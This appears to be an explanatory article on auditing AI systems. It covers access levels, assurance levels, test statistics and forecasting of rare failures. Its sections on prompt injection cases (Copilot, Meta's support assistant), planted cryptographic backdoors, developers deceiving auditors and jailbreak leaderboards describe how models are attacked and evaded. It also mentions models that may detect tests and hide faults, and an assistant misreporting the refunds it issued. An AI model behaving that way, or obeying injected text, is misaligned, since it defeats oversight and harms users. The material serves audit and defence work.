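# Auditing AI systems for technical vulnerabilities: methods, scope and evidence

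## What a technical audit of an AI system involves

In a technical audit of an AI system, auditors systematically check the system against a stated claim or standard, using tests and technical records as evidence. The claim might be that a medical model keeps patients' records private, or that an automated assistant spends money only when the rules allow it. Auditors look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that can lead to failure under attack, in ordinary use or when circumstances change. The model or system they examine is called the target. Auditors may work for the developer or come from outside, and may audit the target before release, after it, or continuously. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information, which a regulator, a court or a customer still has to act on.

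### Audits, benchmarks, red teaming and paperwork

People also use the word "audit" for activities that are only part of one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets people compare models, but a high score on somebody else's tasks may have little bearing on the claim being audited. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, by hand or with automated tools. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but finding nothing proves much less, because the value of that result depends on what the team tried and how hard. A review of paperwork can establish that a company requires human approval for large refunds, but somebody has to test the software to find out whether it enforces the requirement.

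According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test yields observations of behaviour under particular conditions, while an audit also requires a judgement about that evidence. Auditors must decide whether it is enough to support the claim and state the limits of their decision. Red teaming can be part of an audit if the team keeps proper records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes teams that plan their attacks around items in a published risk framework, then log each run, failure and fix, along with the results of repeating the old attacks afterwards.

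Writers do not agree on what "audit" means. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) follows business accounting in using "audit" only for an examination of outcomes and "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind them. Other writers distinguish process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system itself. A technical audit is mainly technology-oriented, though auditors who can read internal documents and talk to staff will also use what they learn from them.

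### What auditors look for

The US standards agency NIST (2025) has catalogued attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems learn from data. The best known attacks manipulate the system's inputs. For example, small alterations to an image have led vision systems to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Prompt injection is the equivalent for systems that read text. An attacker hides instructions in material such as an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* describes a version in which hidden text in an email changes Copilot's summary of the email, so that a fraudulent message appears to come from the assistant itself.

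Private data can leak while a system is in use. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records a case in which researchers at the security firm Varonis found that a specially built link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt and send out the user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026. Training data can also leak. Someone who can only query a medical model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training set. If the set came from a single clinic, finding that the record was included reveals that the person was a patient there.

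Other attackers act earlier, by poisoning the training data. They insert or alter examples so that the trained model makes an error they have chosen. Sometimes the error appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. For example, a model might rank job applicants sensibly but put any CV containing a particular odd phrase at the top.

Many failures occur without an attacker. A model can learn unwanted behaviour because training reinforces whatever the scoring rewards. Flattery is a familiar example, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief about a tax rule because agreeable answers scored well. A system can also fail when conditions change. An image classifier that meets its accuracy target on clear photographs may fall short of it in fog or with a noisy camera, and Owotogbe and colleagues stress that good results under one kind of change do not establish good results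 under another.

An audit also covers the software around the model. On 31 May 2026, word spread on Telegram that Meta's AI support assistant would add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset (Krebs on Security, 2026). Intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House's account, among others. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) put the number of affected accounts in the tens of thousands. The intruders did not have to hide any instructions. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed the decision to give a chatbot control of the entire account-recovery process.

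NIST's catalogue excludes flaws that arise without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and conventional attacks on the platforms that host AI systems. An auditor who worked from that list alone would have a thorough set of attacks to test, but would not check whether a system fails in fog or flatters its users, and quite possibly would not check its password reset process.

### Four kinds of access

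What auditors can test depends on their level of access. The usual classification comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal computations, and train the model further to see what behaviours surface. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff.

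Black-box, grey-box and white-box access give auditors increasing access to the model itself, while outside-the-box access covers other material, such as training data and company documents. An auditor who has the training data but cannot query the model can look for poisoned examples but cannot test any attacks. Access to the weights lets an auditor compute which change to an input would do the most damage, but without documents the auditor may not know how the company uses the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run any procedure they like on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it.

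Definitions of "white-box access" vary. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), include source code and the training procedure, though typically not the training data, while Casper and colleagues exclude source code. It is therefore safer for a report to list what the auditors saw than to mention only "white-box access." Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. Researchers can measure by experiment how much more the deeper kinds of access add.

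### From claim to retest: an invented case

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from a large AI company. The assistant reads customers' email, looks up orders and issues refunds. Before opening it to every customer, the shop hires outside auditors.

The shop and its auditors start by agreeing on a specific claim, because nobody can test "the assistant is safe". According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a testable claim has to specify what is being assessed, how it should behave, under what conditions, and the criterion for passing. The shop and its auditors settle on two requirements for the assistant in its launch configuration, with outsiders free to send it any email. It must never issue a refund above £100 without a staff member's approval, and it must keep each customer's details from every other customer. The shop allows no failures on large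 refunds, since ordinary code can enforce the limit. Disclosures depend on what the model writes, so the shop will accept at most one per 1,000 hostile emails.

The auditors then set the scope, which includes the model, the shop's written instructions to it, the mail connection, the order database, the refund interface and the screen where staff approve payments. They leave out the card company's systems and record the omission.

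The threat model sets out what an attacker can know and do. The auditors consider two attackers, a stranger who can send email but has never seen the assistant's instructions and a dishonest customer with a genuine order. They exclude an employee with a stolen password. They also include other languages, long forwarded threads and the January rush of returns, because the claim could fail under these conditions without any attacker.

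The auditors ask for a copy of the assistant with fictitious orders and no real money. They get logs of every call to the refund interface, the interface's code, and a file of past complaints. They do not get the model's weights, which belong to the AI company, so they could miss a trigger planted in the model. Diakopoulos notes that this is a common difficulty, since the company that deploys a system often depends on another developer's model, and auditors may need access to both.

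The auditors first send ordinary requests, partly to check that the assistant does its job. Then they send emails that hide an instruction to refund the sender in white text on a white background. They also pose as a customer's husband who needs her delivery address. They repeat both successful and unsuccessful attempts, because a language model can respond differently to the same email. Finally, they bypass the model and submit a £5,000 refund directly to the refund interface. If the money moves, the limit existed only in the model's instructions, and the model's good behaviour in chat is not enough to enforce it.

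Next, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides which responses count as failures. For refunds, a rule that checks the payment ledger is enough. The assistant's own reply is unreliable evidence, because the assistant may say it declined a refund that it had already issued, or announce one that never went through. Disclosures are harder to judge, because a reply such as "yes, she still lives in Leeds" reveals a good deal without containing an address. The auditors have two people read a sample of replies and a model read all of them, then examine the cases where the verdicts differ. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful, and this measure has problems of its own.

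Auditors judge an attack's severity by more than how often it succeeds. They also consider how much money or information is at stake, how many people could carry out the attack, how soon the shop would notice and whether it could undo the damage. An attack that works once in 200 attempts matters little if each attempt takes an expert a day, but a great deal if anyone can automate it. The Meta method was severe on nearly every count. It took one short message, and strangers could copy it from a video.

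The report then gives the version and configuration tested, the dates, the auditors' access, the attacks, the number of attempts, the judging rule and the failures, along with whatever the auditors did not examine. If the £5,000 refund went through, the shop moves the limit into the refund interface and the auditors retest. They repeat the attacks that worked, then vary them in case the shop has only blocked the exact wording. They also rerun the ordinary requests, because the fix may have stopped the assistant from paying legitimate refunds. A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is a weak substitute for retesting. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, a Meta spokesperson said on a Monday that the company had already fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts and people in the Telegram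 channels claimed that the method still worked.

### Auditing a model, a system or an organisation

If the assistant passes, the shop can say that this assistant, in this configuration, met this claim, but not that the underlying model is safe in other products or that the shop manages its AI systems well. Diakopoulos separates audits of a model, of its application in a product, and of the governance around it, and each can inform the others.

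Kim and colleagues' method combines interviews with the people responsible for a system and a rubric for assessing both its development process and its results. They applied it to a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They treat process and results as complementary but incomplete signals, and do not claim that a good process causes good results. That caution seems right, given how little evidence connects the two.

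When an audit's scope is narrow, a correct finding can still mislead. In January 2026, researchers who proposed "frontier AI auditing", meaning audits of the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose systems, used the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as sufficient evidence about the whole. They described four ways to make this error, and the shop could make a version of each.

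The shop could have the auditors examine the public assistant while staff use an internal version with a far higher refund limit. Or it could commission a sound audit, then connect a new tool or loosen a filter a week later, which would make the conclusions out of date even though the model hadn't changed. Parts that are safe separately can also fail together. Suppose one component summarises emails accurately and another pays refunds whenever the summary supports them. Both pass their own tests, but once the shop connects them, the summary can repeat a customer's false claim and the payment component will treat it as fact. Lastly, the shop might draw its security boundary too narrowly, guarding the chat window well but leaving the order database open to anyone with an old password. The equivalent mistake is more serious for an AI developer, because a thief who copies the model's weights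 can run the model without any of the safeguards that the company built around its public product.

The researchers conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Their scheme covers developers but not businesses like the shop, which only deploy what others have built. Even so, an audit of the shop is fully credible only if someone has audited the model it uses.

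### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit of a whole company could take three weeks or continue indefinitely, so the same proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could find | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some extra outputs; a limited set of internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
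| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; logs, incident records, some training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas that auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supply chains |
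| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust what the company tells them. At AAL-1, they accept most of its statements. At AAL-2, they rely chiefly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 removes most of that assumption. AAL-4 is meant for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can, and the researchers envision uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

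They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable in the first half of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protection for trade secrets. They called AAL-3 very difficult at the least and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. They estimated that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels, though they described these figures as very uncertain.

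The scale helps stop a three-week test from passing as an investigation of a company. Its levels specify time, access and methods, but none has a measured detection rate. Auditors with more time and access plausibly find more problems, but the table cannot show how many more, or whether a skilled team at AAL-2 would find more than a mediocre one at AAL-3.

### What a reliable audit would need

An audit method's detection rate is the share of known faults it finds, and its miss rate is the share it misses. Measuring either requires knowing the faults beforehand, so researchers sometimes plant them. If these rates are unknown, a report of "no serious vulnerabilities" could mean that the system is sound or that the method failed to find them.

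Auditors also need to measure the judge's false alarms, which can badly distort results when real failures are rare. Suppose the shop's auditors collect 1,000 replies to hostile emails, 10 of which disclose another customer's details. The judge catches 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 harmless replies, or about 20. The auditors then report 28 disclosures, a rate of 2.8%, which is nearly three times the true rate of 1%. Most of the replies they hand over for repair have nothing wrong with them.

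An audit should also be repeatable. If the same team runs it again, they should get a similar result even though the model's replies vary, and a different team with the same access should reach much the same conclusion. If the result depends on who does the audit, customers can't reliably use audits by different teams to compare products.

The result also has to hold in use, so auditors need to check that customers get the configuration that was audited, and check again when it changes. They also need to look at how people use the system. The shop's approval screen may work perfectly in the test but stop very little on a busy Friday, when a tired employee approves forty refunds in ten minutes without reading them. Diakopoulos makes the related point that data real people donate from their own use of a system is more realistic than data from simulated users, and harder for a company to dismiss.

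Current practice does not yet meet this standard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes methods for testing compliance with AI security standards as underdeveloped and suggests supplementing periodic audits with continuous checks that controls still work. Kim and colleagues validated their framework on two systems and in six expert interviews, and they call for larger and longer studies. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for auditing robustness and found strong support for 41 of them. The ratings measure whether practitioners consider the requirements relevant and practical, but nobody has yet tested whether real audits that follow them find more faults.

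## What mathematics says about finding faults by testing

Suppose the online shop's auditors send its assistant 1,000 hostile emails and none extracts another customer's details. The assistant may never disclose such details, or it may do so too rarely for 1,000 emails to reveal it. If the auditors drew the emails at random from the kind the assistant will receive, and each result is independent of the others, they can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

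### The rule of three

Call the true failure rate p. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure.

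The bound for 1,000 clean emails is therefore 0.3%. At that rate, a product used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, auditors need about 30,000 clean trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 uses passes every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
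| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | practically zero |

The shop agreed to accept at most one disclosure per 1,000 hostile emails. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit, its auditors need about 3,000 hostile emails with no disclosures, or about 4,750 in total if one email extracts a customer's details. The 95% means that an assistant above the limit would have passed all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this assistant is below the limit.

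Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520. A model that gave a harmful response to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, but a model that did so for 1 in 100 would complete it without a failure only 0.5% of the time. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Testing with a few hundred prompts gives good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. For example, a clean run of AdvBench is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish between those rates.

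Test prompts are also rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce families of prompts from templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The rule also assumes that every verdict is correct and that each prompt is tried only once, but judges make mistakes and attackers can try again.

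### When use differs from the test

A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Suppose the assistant gives away customers' details whenever an email is in Welsh, and Welsh emails are so rare that none appeared among the 1,000. The upper bound of 0.3% is still correct for emails drawn from that mix. But an attacker who discovers the weakness will write every email in Welsh, and every one will cause a failure. The failure rate could also rise without an attacker if the shop opened a branch in Cardiff and began to receive more emails in Welsh.

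More trials of the same kind don't solve this. Kaur points out that a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on failures in use unless the auditors can justify an assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But that collection mostly records ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

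### Forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test

When the test and real use do draw on the same mix of prompts, auditors can learn more from each prompt than whether it passed. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so two prompts might both pass once even though one would cause a failure in 1 response out of 50 and the other in 1 out of a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt causes a failure its elicitation probability. They estimate it either by sampling many responses or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

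Small probabilities add up across many uses. If people send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to cause a failure, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst of them.

To forecast how bad those will be, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, predicts that under fairly general conditions the points for the highest scores will lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit that line and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, they can see how the probability rises between the top 1% and the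 top 0.1%, and they use the line to estimate it for the top 0.001%, roughly the worst prompt in 100,000.

They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were underestimates, which are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave underestimates 72% of the time.

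Most of these trials measured the probability of one specific answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Extending the forecasts to billions of uses relies on the line staying straight well beyond that range. The researchers suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, which would show whether the forecast still fits and how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour.

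Researchers have since tried to reduce the sampling needed to estimate small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt from just 500 samples. The method alters the model's internal signals to create a less safe version, samples harmful responses from that version, and corrects for how much more likely the alteration made them. An auditor with only black-box access could not create the altered version. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Even with these advances, estimates still depend on the choice of prompts. In tests of 12 models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated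 probability of extreme resource consumption varied substantially with the prompt distribution.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Forecasting works only if the test contains hints of the failure, and a malicious developer can build a model that gives none. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model with a hidden backdoor. With a secret key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

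The firm can build such a model using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The firm adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves as before. The bank's auditors would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

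This construction works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. No one has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also covers only efficient auditors, whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, because an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

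An auditor with white-box access might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't disguise it. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even white-box access is not enough for some simple networks. These networks have a single hidden layer, whose incoming weights the trainer draws at random and doesn't change afterwards. A malicious trainer can draw them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient method can tell the altered network from one trained honestly. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the proof for another assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data.

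The white-box theorem does not cover networks whose weights all change during training, as they do in modern language models. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trigger would survive further training. They prove that a signature-based trigger can survive, because a developer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. These results rule out any efficient test that is guaranteed to find every trigger, but they don't imply that real models contain such triggers or that auditors can't find cruder ones.

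The same paper offers partial remedies. If the bank needs only computing power, it can supply the random numbers itself and require cryptographic proof that the firm ran an agreed training procedure. Such proofs take the firm far more work than the training alone, and the approach is much harder to apply when the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the model.

Later work has extended the argument to contexts that testers seldom sample. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), black-box testing cannot reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones when the number of tests multiplied by the frequency of the dangerous context is around one or less. For example, 10,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing a context that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not overcome this limit, but the paper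 also proves that auditors can overcome it by probing the model's internals. This is consistent with the white-box theorem as long as the probed models contain some readable internal sign of the fault, which Goldwasser and colleagues' altered networks conceal.

### Developers who answer strategically

A developer that can recognise the auditor's questions can deceive the auditor without a hidden trigger. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, but Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

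Most of the formal work on this problem concerns models that make yes-or-no decisions and a fairness measure called the demographic parity gap. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10.

A company might pass an audit with one model and then release another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the company must keep every answer it gave the auditors but can change all the others. If its type of model can reproduce any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing questions protects the auditors better than randomly sampling the right number of people from each group. If they check 10% of each group, two models that agree on every checked answer can still have gaps between the groups that differ by 1.8, on a scale from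 −1 to 1. In experiments on three datasets, simple linear models left much less room for manipulation than flexible ones on the larger datasets.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can add after an audit of a given size. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves half of each group. To create the widest gap in approval rates, it would reject the 500 approved women and approve the 500 rejected men. Even if auditors check 200 of those 1,000 people, the lender can change the other 800 decisions and open a gap of 0.8. Larger audits reduce the possible gap but do not eliminate it unless they cover everyone whose decision the lender would want to change.

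The theorem describes a worst case, because it assumes the lender has unlimited computing power and doesn't count the money the lender would lose through such odd lending decisions. When the researchers limited the lender to ordinary statistical models and neural networks, it could add less unfairness than the theorem allows. Auditors can also ask new questions after the release, since the lender only has to keep the answers they have already seen. This helps only if the lender can't tell the auditors from its customers.

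A company that does recognise them can keep its model and lie during the audit. Auditors might catch it by comparing its answers with cases they already understand, such as social media posts for which they know the right moderation decision. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this check fails if the company knows what the auditors know. Their short proof assumes that at least one fair set of answers would look plausible to the auditors. A company that knows what they find plausible can then work out such a set and submit it.

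If the auditors keep their labelled cases private, the company has to guess which false answers will look plausible, and it may change so many that the auditors detect the manipulation. The guarantees assume that an honest company's model always matches the auditors' labels closely enough to avoid suspicion. The formula for the detection rate also assumes that every model the auditors would find plausible is equally likely, which simplifies the mathematics but isn't based on how companies behave.

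In 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed a way to hide an audit's questions from the company being audited. If the company knows which 400 people are in an audit of two equal groups, it can hide a gap between the groups that exceeds the permitted level by 0.01 by changing two answers. The auditors might include five people whose true answers they have already obtained from another source. Even if the company recognises each of these checks only 20% of the time, the auditors have about a 2% chance of catching the lie.

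Under the new protocol, the company must first answer for a much larger set of people and commit to those answers. The auditors then use a cryptographic method to retrieve the answers they want without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers will be checked, it has to spread its lies across the whole set. In the researchers' calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance stayed very low, even with 50 checks, on a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases. The theorem also shows only how many changes are enough for the company to pass with a chosen probability. A company willing to risk more might make fewer changes and be harder to catch.

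Other researchers model how developers respond once they know how an audit works. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) considers audits that add noise to published statistics to protect individuals, and gives an example in which allocating effort in proportion to harm is not the best strategy. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes a certificate to guard against platforms improving the measured number without reducing the harm, but tests it only on synthetic data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports experiments on detecting manipulated answers.

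### Guarantees for small changes to an input

Certified robustness uses proof instead of testing a sample of cases. For a given input, a certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the model's output by more than a stated amount. This guarantee covers every such change, including untested ones that an attacker would choose.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. Two inputs that are very close together produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so their averaged answers must be close too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this that holds even if a malicious developer built the model. Auditors can therefore neutralise a trigger without finding it, provided that the trigger needs only a small change to the input.

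A developer who knows the size limit can design a trigger that needs a change larger than the limit. Raising the limit requires more noise, which eventually makes the model less accurate. To prove that smoothing preserves accuracy, the researchers need assumptions about how smoothly the correct answers vary from one input to the next, but users can also check accuracy by testing.

For a vision system, a certificate might guarantee that no change in pixel values within a small set limit will make the system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A sticker or fog could exceed that limit. The certificate also guarantees only that the system's reading stays the same, so a system that misreads the original sign may still misread it after any permitted change. A useful limit is even harder to define for the shop's assistant, because an attacker can rewrite an entire email and still ask for the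 same customer's address.

### What auditors still have to measure

Theory is most useful to auditors when they plan a test and decide what they can claim from it. They can use it to calculate how many trials a claim requires, and it gives them good reason to keep their questions and reference data private. If an untrusted developer trained the model, they should also ask who controlled the training process, including its random numbers. Auditors cannot use theory to predict how customers will use the system next year or to determine whether a particular developer is cheating.

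They also cannot calculate how good their own red team is. Kaur uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure against a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model, so it is weak evidence. Even if the team sends a hundred prompts, the whole campaign counts as one trial, because the team chooses each prompt in response to the last reply.

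Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build reference models with known faults, which they could use to measure a red team's detection rate, but almost never publish that rate. Even a published rate could be too high for the model under audit, because that model may detect the test and suppress a fault that the reference model readily shows.

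## Attack tests and what their success rates measure

Developers rarely publish their red teams' detection rates. They more often publish attack success rates, which readers use to rank models. A model with a 2% rate may not be safer than one with an 8% rate, because the two figures may come from different attacks, different judges and different definitions of an attempt.

### From forbidden outcome to percentage

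A red team starts by deciding which outcomes count as failures. For a chat model, a failure is usually a useful answer to a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. For the online shop's assistant, failures would include issuing a large refund without approval. The team then writes specific goals for the attacker, because nobody can judge consistently whether a reply "helps with crime".

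Next, the team generates attempts. An experienced person can write them by hand, a program can combine known techniques in thousands of ways, or another language model can write them. Some teams use a language model without safety training for this, since an ordinary one might refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of requests.

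Static attacks stay the same whatever the target replies. In an adaptive search, the attacker reads each reply and changes the next attempt. Some programs keep rewriting a single prompt, while others develop several versions at once and drop the least promising. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing, because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences.

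A judge then decides which attempts succeeded. During an adaptive search, a quick scoring model often guides the attack, and a stricter judge may review the apparent successes afterwards. Finally, the team divides the number of successes by the number of attempts, goals or attack methods. The choice of denominator can produce very different percentages from the same replies.

### Chat models and agents

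When a red team tests a chat model, the person typing is the attacker and the failure is something the model writes. An agent uses tools to act for its user, and it may read emails, web pages or files written by strangers. An attacker can put instructions in that material, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the user. To test for this, the red team has to build a working environment, such as an inbox or a code repository, and decide which parts of it an attacker could control. Judging the result is often easier than with a chat model, because a program can check whether the agent sent the file or made the payment the attacker wanted.

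A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### Two tests of chat models

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the flagship chat models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected 67 techniques, such as fictional framings and false claims of authority, mostly from publications, code and online forums. The team combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The attacks carried requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological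 and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, which already took 60,000 attempts per model. If an attack succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in that domain. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

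Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 attacks that the expert chose, 385 worked against Grok, 231 worked against Gemini, and none worked against the other two.

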